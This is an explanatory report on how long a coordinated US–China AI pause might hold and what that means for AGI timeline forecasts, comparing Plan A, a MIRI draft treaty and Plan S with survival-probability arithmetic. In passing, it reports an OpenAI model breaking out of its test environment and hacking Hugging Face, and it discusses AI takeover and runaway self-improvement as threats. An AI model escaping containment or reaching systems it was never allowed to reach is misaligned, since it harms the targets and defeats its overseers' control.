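# How long a coordinated AI pause would last, and what that does to AI timeline forecasts

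## What is a coordinated AI pause, and when is one credibly established?

A coordinated AI pause is an agreement between states, binding at least the United States and China, to stop training AI systems more capable than an agreed level. None exists as of December 2026, though several groups have described in some detail what one might look like. The length of a pause matters for forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, because one that held for ten years could delay it by about a decade, while one that collapsed after a year would hardly delay it. How long a pause would last is a separate question from whether governments would ever sign one.

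### Training, compute and superintelligence

Training a modern AI model means feeding enormous amounts of text and other data to a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the weights a little at each step so that the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Frontier training means training models at or beyond the level of the current best. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a large training run takes more than 10²⁴ of them (a one followed by 24 zeros). Compute refers to the chips, data centres and electricity that do the work.

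Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do most human knowledge work. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that the term is vague on purpose and that people disagree about whether current models already qualify. Superintelligence has a more precise meaning, which is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Kokotajlo's definition adds that it would be faster and cheaper than those experts.

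People who want a pause worry most that AI systems that can do AI research could speed up the development of their own successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, leaving little time to find out whether the systems are safe.

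Governments could ration frontier AI, unlike most software, because developing it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and draw as much electricity as a power plant produces. Alexander reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Both figures come from the same team, so the second does little to confirm the first.

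A limit on computation covers only one input, however. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a stronger model every year. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research as well as chips, and say that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today but might not be if they waited.

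### Four arrangements that people call a pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal called Plan A. Semafor described it as a temporary pause of frontier research, while Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the group's phrase "verified slowdown". Each description fits part of the plan. The word "pause" covers at least four arrangements that would last for very different lengths of time.

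If one company stops training, its rivals carry on, so this delays the frontier by at most the company's lead over them. The company can also start again whenever its management changes its mind.

Several companies can halt voluntarily, which covers more of the frontier, but they have no strong way to check on each other, and any company that stays out gains. Even if every American developer halted, the time gained would be limited. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States pausing alone might gain only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. President Trump put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* in September 2026. Some people in the industry seem to have concluded that states have to be involved. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition asking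 for a government power to slow development in coordination with other governments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

A coordinated AI pause, in the sense that matters for timeline forecasts, is a verified agreement between states not to train AI beyond a set level of capability, or beyond a proxy such as the amount of training computation. Each state forbids anyone on its territory to exceed the limit and gives the others the means to check. The agreement would need to include at least the United States and China, and those two may not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between them without global enforcement would fail once the next-closest country caught up, likely in a couple of years.

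States can also agree to a slowdown, in which capability still rises, but only as fast as the parties raise a shared ceiling. This is harder to run than a fixed limit because the parties have to agree repeatedly on what to allow next, rather than just have inspectors settle whether anyone exceeded the limit. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A contains no procedure for reaching these agreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, American regulators want it banned, and the two countries' leaders bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that binds both sides. One of Plan A's writers replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. That may well be true, but the agreement could collapse during any such dispute,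 so an estimate of how long a slowdown would last does not directly apply to a fixed halt.

### Plan A, the Scher draft and Plan S

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* sets out Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the United States makes a deal with China in 2029. Both countries declare their data centres, and all new training stops for a while. Training resumes in the early 2030s inside monitored facilities. Companies publish their research methods but keep their model weights private, and the two governments raise the limit on AI capabilities together and at the same rate.

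In 2035 they stop again, at top-expert-dominating AI, meaning systems that are at least as good as the best human experts, and cheaper and faster. Researchers and those same AI systems then spend about five years on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence follows in 2040. Without a deal, the scenario assumes it would arrive in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox note that the second halt can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. So Plan A consists of two pauses with a slowdown between them, and the agreement has to work for about ten years.

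In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates from Plan A's own figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the agreement holds back software progress. Computing power that builds up during a pause and speeds development once the pause ends is called a compute overhang. This overhang could make a late failure of the agreement more dangerous than an early one.

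The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much closer to a plain stop. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would prevent developers from repeating some training runs they had already completed. People could still use existing models. Anyone holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft sets no end date, and the halt would last until development can go ahead safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

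Plan S would shut down frontier development altogether, and for much longer than Plan A would. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) describes it as "Shut It All Down". The name covers several proposals. Some supporters have in mind a halt of at least three to five years, followed by very slow progress, and others want more than 25 years. In one variant, governments would dismantle chip factories and their equipment, so that anyone restarting the race would first have to rebuild the industry.

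In the AI Futures Project's replies to readers, one team member called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. According to Mowshowitz, the group doesn't recommend Plan S because it thinks the agreement would be unstable over time and governments would be hard to persuade. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who leans toward Plan S, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch.

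A good part of this disagreement is about how long an agreement would last. There would be little reason to hurry toward expert-level AI in the first five years of an agreement that could hold for thirty. But if the agreement is likely to fail within ten years, halting AI progress loses time in which stronger AI systems could have helped with safety research.

### When a pause counts as established

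A coordinated pause is credibly established once the agreement is in force, each side has checked the compute the other declared, and each has watched the other comply for long enough to have noticed an open violation. It is more useful to measure the pause's length from this point than from the signing. A year of observed compliance seems a reasonable requirement, though the exact figure is arbitrary.

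A pause could be signed long before it is credibly established. Alexander says the monitoring equipment Plan A relies on would take one or two years to get ready. The Scher draft avoids some of this delay by posting inspectors where the chips are from the beginning. The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 falls well short of establishing a pause because it set no limit on training. It produced a channel for AI incidents and a planned dialogue.

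Passing the test does not rule out cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1.5% of existing chips might remain untraced. A government could use them for a covert project, a secret AI programme that violates the agreement. What such a project could achieve depends partly on the other side's response window, which is the time it has to answer a rival's secret advance before it loses its position.

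A forecast that starts from an established pause assumes that probably the hardest political step has already been taken. By then the United States has accepted limits on an industry it leads, China has accepted foreign inspection, and both have overruled companies with a great deal to lose. The prospects for this currently look poor. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, and Trump said after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". These are reasons to doubt that a pause will begin. Also using them to argue that an established pause would soon collapse counts the same obstacle twice, because if the pause exists, something has already changed both governments' minds, perhaps a frightening accident or a shift in public opinion.

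Whatever led governments to agree to a pause could also lose its influence over time. Davidson points out that presidents change and popular support for a pause may wane, and the deal would need the consent of each new government. The fact that a pause was established is therefore good evidence of political will at the time, but weaker evidence that whoever is in office eight years later will support it.

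### Three probabilities

People arguing about a pause tend to conflate three probabilities: that a pause is ever established, that an established pause is still working *t* years later (its survival probability, *S(t)*), and that superintelligence arrives by a given date.

To estimate the survival probability, a forecaster has to decide what counts as failure. A breakdown occurs when the agreement ends openly and the parties go back to racing. Impairment occurs when the agreement formally remains in force but no longer restrains development as intended. Counting only breakdowns as failures gives a higher survival probability than counting both.

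The hazard rate is the rate at which an agreement fails at a given moment, given that it has held until then. Suppose that an agreement has a 10% chance of failing in each year that it reaches. (The figure is invented for the arithmetic.) Then

*S(t)* = 0.9*ᵗ*

and the chance that the agreement is still working is 90% after one year, 59% after five and 35% after ten. After thirty years, a span that the longer versions of Plan S would need, it is 4%. The odds of survival fall below even after about six and a half years. Strictly speaking the hazard rate here is 0.105 a year, because the rate applies continuously and the 10% is what it adds up to over twelve months.

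The hazard might fall over time as inspectors gain experience and the parties grow used to each other, or rise as training becomes cheaper and easier to hide. The survival probability also depends on when counting starts. If an agreement has a 20% chance of failing in its first year and a 5% chance in each year after that, its chance of lasting ten years from the day it takes effect is 50%. From its first anniversary, its chance of lasting another ten years is 60%. Two forecasters could agree about these risks and still give different numbers because one started counting after the riskiest year had passed.

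The chance that a working pause exists ten years after its establishment date is the probability that it is established multiplied by the probability that, once established, it survives ten years. If those probabilities are 10% and 35%, the result is 3.5%. To predict when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster also needs a no-pause forecast, meaning a distribution of arrival dates that assumes no coordinated pause, and some view of how fast development would go once a pause ended.

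The chance of superintelligence also differs from the chance that the pause has failed. After a breakdown, developers would still have to build superintelligence, which would be quick if there were a large compute overhang and slow if governments had dismantled the chip factories. A covert project might succeed while the agreement was formally in force. The parties can also end a pause together because they decide it has done its job, as they do in Plan A in 2040. That brings superintelligence closer but isn't a failure of the agreement, so a forecaster has to model it separately from the risk of collapse.

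## Do AI timeline forecasts allow for a pause, and how likely do they say one is?

Most well-known forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume no coordinated pause. Forecasters often state this assumption in a footnote or an appendix, and people who quote the dates tend to leave it out. For example, in the June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He adds in a footnote that these figures assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. Later in the post, he puts the chance of a US–China pause at about 40%, so quoting 2034 as his unconditional prediction leaves out an outcome he considers almost as likely as not.

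### What the published dates assume

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out even more, because the group has now decided that they are all conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. In August 2026, it acknowledged that it hadn't been clear about whether its dates were for when AI milestones would actually appear, or for when they would appear if only technical difficulty held developers back. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite.

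This makes its older numbers hard to interpret. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It is unclear how much political delay, if any, those medians included. The August forecasts are slightly earlier and include no political delay.

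The new condition excludes much more than Alexander's footnote, which excludes only a catastrophe and an international pause. It also excludes a domestic licensing law or a voluntary halt by one company, since either would make progress slower than technically feasible. Even the group's reasons for caution are technical. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% because of rough input data, possible bottlenecks in making AI reliable, and unknown unknowns. The 20% he leaves for after 2035 is not an allowance for government intervention.

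Surveys of AI researchers are harder to classify. In the largest one, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The equivalent date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. For the first question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A worldwide halt to frontier training would disrupt scientific activity, but a respondent who thought a halt was wise might not have called the disruption negative. My guess is that few respondents thought much about a halt.

 

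By contrast, the main AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines its users' predictions, is when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, whether or not there is a pause. A pause that delayed the announcement would delay the answer, so users should allow for one. In 2025 they gave about an 80% chance by 2050, for a milestone weaker than most definitions of AGI. We can't tell from that figure how much of the remaining 20% comes from a possible pause. Users could think AGI is hard and that a pause won't happen, or they could give AGI a 95% chance without a pause and see a 16% chance of a pause that lasts past 2050. A forecaster who starts from the Metaculus figure and adds a delay for a possible pause may therefore be counting the pause twice.

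Forecasters have reasonable grounds for excluding a pause. Governments can use such forecasts to see what to expect if they do nothing, and excluding a pause keeps a technical question separate from a political one. But if regulation delays AI by twenty years, all these forecasts will look badly wrong, because they left out the largest influence on the date.

### The 1-in-19 calculation

Even a small chance of a lasting pause puts a limit on how confident anyone can be that AGI will arrive by a given year. Participants in an online discussion of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of an unchecked race, worked through the arithmetic. Suppose AGI has a 95% chance of arriving by 2050 if there is no pause, and that any pause lasts past 2050 and prevents AGI for as long as it lasts. If *p* is the chance of a pause, then

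*P*(no AGI by 2050) = 0.05 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 0.05 + 0.95*p*

A forecaster who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by a given date without a pause can stay above 90% overall only if they put the chance of a pause below 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. This assumes that a pause would delay AGI past that date, so a pause with probability *p* lowers the overall chance to 0.95(1 − *p*).

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 95%. One participant thought that was too confident for AI that can automate virtually all cognitive work. Starting from 80% instead, the chance of no AGI by 2050 is 0.20 + 0.80*p*, and *p* has to reach 25% to double the original 20%. A possible pause therefore raises the chance of no AGI proportionally most for people who are surest that AGI is coming soon.

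The calculation also assumes that every pause lasts past 2050, which would mean twenty years for a pause that began in 2030. If there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 despite a pause, because the agreement fails or somebody evades it, the threshold for *p* rises from 1 in 19 to 1 in 13. With the invented 10% yearly risk of failure from the previous section, only 12% of pauses would survive for twenty years. If AGI were as likely by 2050 after a failed pause as it would have been without one, the threshold would rise to about 43%. That last assumption understates the effect of a pause, since an agreement that failed in 2048 would leave developers little time, but it shows how much the result depends on assuming that pauses last.

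In the same discussion, one participant guessed that there was about a 3% chance of a coordinated pause of more than three decades before "very scary AI", meaning whatever AI one fears might take over, and was sympathetic to lower figures. Another objected that people shouldn't put probabilities on things they can influence, just as a married person shouldn't forecast their own divorce, and should believe in pausing instead. The first participant replied that their estimate would be the same if they were going to be hit by a bus tomorrow. That seems right for a forecast, because one person's efforts barely change the odds of a US-China treaty.

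The 3% is an informal guess at the chance that a pause both begins and lasts for more than thirty years. It is consistent with a 15% chance that a pause begins if one in five pauses would last that long, or with a 40% chance if about one in thirteen would. The 3% therefore doesn't show that its author was much more pessimistic about diplomacy than people who gave higher chances of a pause beginning.

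### How likely is a pause to begin?

Alexander estimates that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and opened negotiations with China, there would be a 15% chance of achieving a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries agree to such a pause at some time before "the point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

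It may look odd that the second number is higher, given that it doesn't take American willingness for granted. The difference is that the 15% applies to the world of mid-2026, with the Trump administration somehow wanting a deal but nothing else changed. Alexander expects that this administration would mishandle the talks, and notes that China experts in Washington regard Beijing as a bad negotiating partner. The 40% allows years for a new government, or for a frightening accident. He gives even odds to a "warning shot" before the point of no return, by which he means an AI-related disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the September 11 attacks or the arrival of COVID in March 2020. If a pause had a 20% chance without a warning shot, his overall 40% would imply a 60% chance with one. (The 20% is invented, but any similar split shows how much of his estimate could rest on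 an accident.)

The 40% can't be used directly in a forecast of AGI, however. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that the point of no return comes ten years or more after AGI, so some of the pauses he is counting would begin too late to delay AGI. In his most likely scenario, the point of no return falls around 2040. If the chance of a pause is the same each year until then, 40% over fifteen or so years works out to a little over 3% a year, or about 13% by 2030 and 24% by 2034, his median date for AGI. But he counts only well-designed pauses, and a badly designed one could also delay AGI.

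Alexander also thinks a pause is more likely if AI develops slowly, because there is more time for warning shots and negotiations. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use the same probability of a pause for every possible arrival date. There is hardly any time to agree on a pause if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028, but nearly two decades if it would arrive in 2045.

The people who wrote Plan A are less hopeful about it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five of them gave it between a 3% and a 15% chance of happening. They gave 25–50% to Plan D, in which companies race at close to full speed. Their low numbers for Plan A are more credible because they have an obvious reason to talk up their plan. But Plan A is a specific agreement that combines a verified slowdown with the publication of nearly all AI research. A deal that kept research secret wouldn't count, and the team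 put Plan S, the complete shutdown, under "Other". For Plan A or something like it, the team's range is 5–20%. The chance of any coordinated pause should be higher again, though probably not by much, because the same two governments would have to agree to it.

Kokotajlo has since become slightly more optimistic. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, the host of the Lawfare podcast read out Kokotajlo's new odds, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute them. Plan A, a treaty, had risen from 15% to 18%, and Plan D, an unrestrained race, had fallen from 30% to 20%. His original 15% was already at the top of the five authors' range, so the 18% is the view of the group's most optimistic member. Most of the ten points Plan D lost must have gone to other outcomes, which include domestic regulation and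 American attempts to sabotage China's AI programme.

Some critics think even these odds rest on doubtful assumptions. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI isn't enough to produce a deal that both the US and China would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Being able to detect violations wouldn't give either country a reason to accept the rules. Friedman also doubts that understanding the stakes would persuade China's leaders, who might still prefer weaker AI that they control.

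Alexander partly answers this in Astral Codex Ten by arguing that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for it. That explains why China might accept a pause, but it does little to answer Friedman's point about Washington, because the US is ahead and would have to give up its lead. The best reply is probably that American leaders might stop valuing the lead. They would be giving up much less if they came to believe that whoever won the race would lose control of the AI. A warning shot would have to bring them to roughly this belief, which is why estimates of a pause depend so much on whether one happens.

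An earlier two-day workshop, which Metaculus held in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tried to study that connection. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part. They defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that prompted a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. That threshold is far lower than the one for Alexander's warning shot, so a forecast of a pause after a moderate catastrophe would be little help in estimating the odds of one after something on the scale of September 11. Only five or six people on average answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

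The workshop's scenario for a lasting pause also relies on an outdated assumption. In it, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first, then complies because its access to AI chips depends on joining. The participants assumed that China would be at least five years behind by then. The gap is now between six months and a little over a year, so the United States has less to threaten China with, although China might also have more to offer in a deal between near-equals.

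On a Metaculus question from 2024, 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that any of three leading American labs would declare a halt to its largest training runs for safety reasons by the end of 2025. None did. Older forecasts about companies, like this one, have little bearing on an agreement between states.

All the estimates of the chance of a US–China agreement before AI becomes unstoppable are about 5% or higher, except the lowest Plan A estimate. If pauses reliably lasted for decades, a chance that high would make it hard to defend 95% confidence in AGI by 2050.

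### The politics in December 2026

The subject has become much more prominent since the summer. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until July the companies had basically said they would race ahead, and that he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the employees' petition very encouraging. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post set off an online panic in September, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. This resembles Alexander's "fuzzy" warning shot, a general feeling that AI is getting too powerful too quickly.

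It has not produced a government that wants a pause. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) quoted the president telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. A coordinated pause is supposed to meet that condition, but Trump has shown no sign of seeking one.

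Britain has gone furthest in calling for international rules. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit on training, but the compact could still build habits and institutions that a later pause would need, such as a shared way to report incidents.

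Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval to release an advanced model, but not to train one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what a pause would need, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any of these bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

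A domestic law could make a coordinated pause more likely. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in Plan A before the deal with China. He thinks the United States would have a better chance of reaching an agreement if it already had a good version of the rules in force at home. American politicians who worry about China usually want the reverse, with no limits at home until China accepts the same ones.

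As things stand, a pause before January 2029 would require Trump to change his mind, or an accident large enough to make him do so. Much of the probability in these estimates therefore depends on the next president, and on whether there is still time to act when that president takes office. If Kokotajlo's April median is right, the leading company will have automated its coding about six months earlier. If AGI arrives around Alexander's median of 2034, the next president will have a full term to negotiate.

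## How likely do forecasters think an established pause is to hold?

The AI Futures Project gives the agreement in its own Plan A roughly even odds of lasting ten years, in a supplement on what it calls deal decline. Friedman, who cites the figure against the plan, reports it as about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within that time. This is the most explicit estimate anyone has made. Other people have estimated how many years a pause could gain, but without including the chance that the pause fails.

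### The deal decline estimate

Decline covers both breakdown, where the agreement ends openly, and impairment, where it stays in force without doing its job. One Plan A author, explaining a preference for Plan A over Plan S, put the risk of decline at roughly 35–40% within five years, with wide error bars, and thought breakdown and impairment contributed about equally. If the same split holds over ten years, each has a 24% chance of happening. The agreement's chance of lasting ten years is then 76% if only breakdown counts as failure, and 52% if impairment counts too.

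Impairment could be hard to recognise while it was happening. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic imagined an Indian company publishing a training method that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time the American regulator has opened talks with the Indian one, European and American companies have copied the method. No catastrophe has followed, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. No one in this scenario leaves the agreement, and it would be difficult to say when it failed. The critic doubted that regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

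A second Plan A author puts the ten-year risk at about 50%, but was citing the supplement, so this is the same estimate, rounded. The team could be biased in either direction, because a high risk of decline makes its plan look fragile but is also the team's main reason for preferring Plan A to a longer halt.

One person who has run several war games of this sort of agreement, in which people play the governments involved, reported that the agreement often broke down, although there were ways to make leaving harder. This is probably weak evidence, since players get through years of diplomacy in an afternoon and don't have to live with the results.

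The 48% is also specific to Plan A, which involves growing computing power and repeated negotiations. A fixed halt would give the two governments less to argue about, but also fewer benefits to protect.

### From ten years to a yearly risk

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the survival probability is

*S(t)* = *e*^(−λ*t*)

Setting *S*(10) = 0.52 gives λ = −ln(0.52)/10, or about 6.5% a year. The agreement then has a half-life of ln(2)/λ, or about 10.6 years. It has a 27% chance of lasting twenty years and a 14% chance of lasting thirty.

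The five-year estimate doesn't fit a constant rate, however. At 6.5% a year, only 28% of agreements would fail within five years, but the Plan A author said 35–40%. If the figure is 37.5%, then 62.5% of agreements survive the first five years, and 83% of those must last another five for 52% to be working after ten. The hazard rate must then average about 9.4% a year in the first five years and 3.7% in the next five. If the five-year risk is 35%, the rate falls less, from 8.6% to 4.5%. Together, the two estimates imply that the annual risk of failure is about twice as high in the first five years as in the next five, or somewhat more.

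The table compares a steady risk with a falling one. The falling version uses the 37.5% figure and extrapolates by holding the rate at 3.7% after the tenth year.

| Years since the deal began | Chance it still works, steady risk | Chance it still works, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 63% |
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 20 | 27% | 36% |
| 30 | 14% | 25% |
| 50 | 4% | 12% |

An agreement meant to last ten years would restrain AI for about seven years on average, whether or not the risk of collapse is assumed to fall over time. That assumption matters much more beyond ten years. By year thirty, assuming a falling risk nearly doubles the chance that the agreement still holds.

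These figures count from the start of the deal, but a pause is only credibly established after about a year of observed compliance. With the steady risk, surviving that year doesn't change the chance of lasting ten more. With the falling risk, an agreement that survives its first year has a 55% chance of lasting ten more, three percentage points higher than at the start. The gain is small because the calculation spreads the early risk evenly over five years. It would be larger if most of that risk fell in the first year, when inspectors are new and the monitoring equipment may not be ready.

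### Why the risk would change over time

Some of the early danger to a pause is economic. Another participant in the Plan A discussion expected a huge stock market crash when governments announced the deal, because investors would fear that the initial halt might never end. The companies that lost most would presumably lobby to reverse the deal straight away, before anyone had benefited.

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a reason for the risk to fall later, which is that AI systems would be poor at enforcing the agreement at first but would get much better at it. Once lie detection worked well on people, anyone planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test. This could reduce secret violations, as long as leaders agreed to be tested. It would do little to stop a president from openly withdrawing the United States, and open breakdowns make up about half of the estimated risk.

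The risk varies from year to year because of elections and successions. In Plan A the deal begins in 2029, so new US presidential terms start in January 2033 and 2037. If the whole 48% came from those two dates, each would need a 28% chance of ending or gutting the agreement. The real risk is spread more widely, but a pause is still probably safer in the middle of a supportive president's term than the average yearly rate suggests. Xi Jinping is 73 and would be in his mid-eighties by the end of a ten-year deal signed in 2029, so the deal might well have to survive a change of leader in Beijing too.

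Each side could also come to have more to gain from leaving the deal, and more reason to fear that the other would leave first. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, about five times faster. On Plan A's growth figures, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Companies would meanwhile publish algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the agreement could start using them all at once.

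For Plan A, then, the risk may well fall for a few years and rise again as computing power builds up, which would make the falling-risk column too optimistic after year ten. If governments get through the first few years, the column is a better guide to a plain halt, because computing power doesn't build up under a halt and there are fewer decisions to disagree about.

### Would both countries keep wanting the deal?

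Friedman's point that monitoring gives a country no reason to accept the rules also applies after the deal starts, because technology, leaders and relative power keep changing. Friedman adds that the monitoring isn't really "trustless", because each country still has to trust the other to declare its chips accurately at the start and not to use inspections for spying. Both also have to trust the people who settle disputes.

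Plan A's own numbers support the point about power. According to Forethought, the American share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%, so the American lead would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. Plan A also has each country keep a reserve of chips in the pre-deal proportions, and calls for all other chips to be destroyed if the deal fails. An American president in 2037 could therefore expect a collapse to restore roughly the old ten-to-one lead. China would still have caught up in algorithms, and the economic damage would be enormous, but for a president who cared mainly about staying ahead of China, the case for leaving would grow stronger each year.

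In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's authors conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then be more likely to want one. This may help explain how a deal could begin, since negotiators might find a moment when both sides feel insecure. It doesn't explain why the deal would last, because it has to suit both countries at the same time, and a shift in power that makes one keener makes the other less so.

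Fear of losing control of AI might persuade Washington to give up its lead, and it could also keep both countries in the deal. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that this would be enough, because each country could still gain an advantage by going slightly beyond the agreed limit, however dangerous both think AI is. More fear would lead them to set a lower limit, but each would then be tempted to exceed that one. The critic who had imagined the Indian company replied that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

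Whether a pause holds depends largely on the consequences of a small violation. If the limit is well below the point where AI becomes uncontrollable, a state can exceed it slightly and gain an advantage without much danger to itself, so fear gives it little reason to comply. If the limit is just below that point, a violation could be suicidal, and a government that understood this would have a strong reason to comply, though it might misjudge where the point is.

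The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects the agreement to fail in a more lopsided way. It argues that the rule of law would make American companies mostly obey the limits, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from speeding up while everyone else slowed down. In this report's terms, the institute predicts early impairment, followed by breakdown if the United States finds out. The argument is strongest against an agreement that each country enforces only on itself. Plan A and the Scher draft would both put foreign inspectors at the data centres to prevent such cheating, so they would fail in this way only if China could deceive or exclude the inspectors.

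Friedman would start with narrower obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. An agreement like this might last longer because it requires less of each government. But it would delay AI much less in its early years, so the total delay might not be longer even if the agreement lasted longer.

### Claims that a pause could buy decades

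Scott Alexander suggested that a good slowdown could gain 20–50 years. A participant in the Plan A discussion proposed that governments heavily restrict the chip supply while letting research on algorithms continue, and thought this alone would gain 15–30 years in many cases. Some supporters of Plan S want a halt of more than 25 years.

These periods are longer than the 10.6-year half-life, but neither accounts for the chance that a government quits early. The 15–30 years is an estimate of how long it would take to reach superintelligence with few chips if the restrictions stayed in place, and the 25 years is a goal. At the steady 6.5% annual rate, an agreement would have a 38% chance of lasting fifteen years, a 20% chance of lasting twenty-five and a 4% chance of lasting fifty. For an even chance of lasting twenty-five years, its average risk of collapse could be no more than 2.8% a year,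 less than half the rate implied by the Plan A estimate.

The delay to frontier AI can outlast the agreement, though. The critic with the Indian example proposed the variant of Plan S that would dismantle the chip industry, destroy many existing chips and disperse the expert teams. The critic guessed that it would then take 10–20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, even if everyone tried to go at full speed. On that guess, a deal that collapsed after five years would still delay frontier AI by 15–25 years, and governments could revive the deal during the rebuilding. The rebuilding time is one person's guess, and a government that thought it was in a race might rebuild faster. But a forecaster still needs to consider how much chip-making capacity, hardware and expertise would remain after a pause, as well as how long the pause would last.

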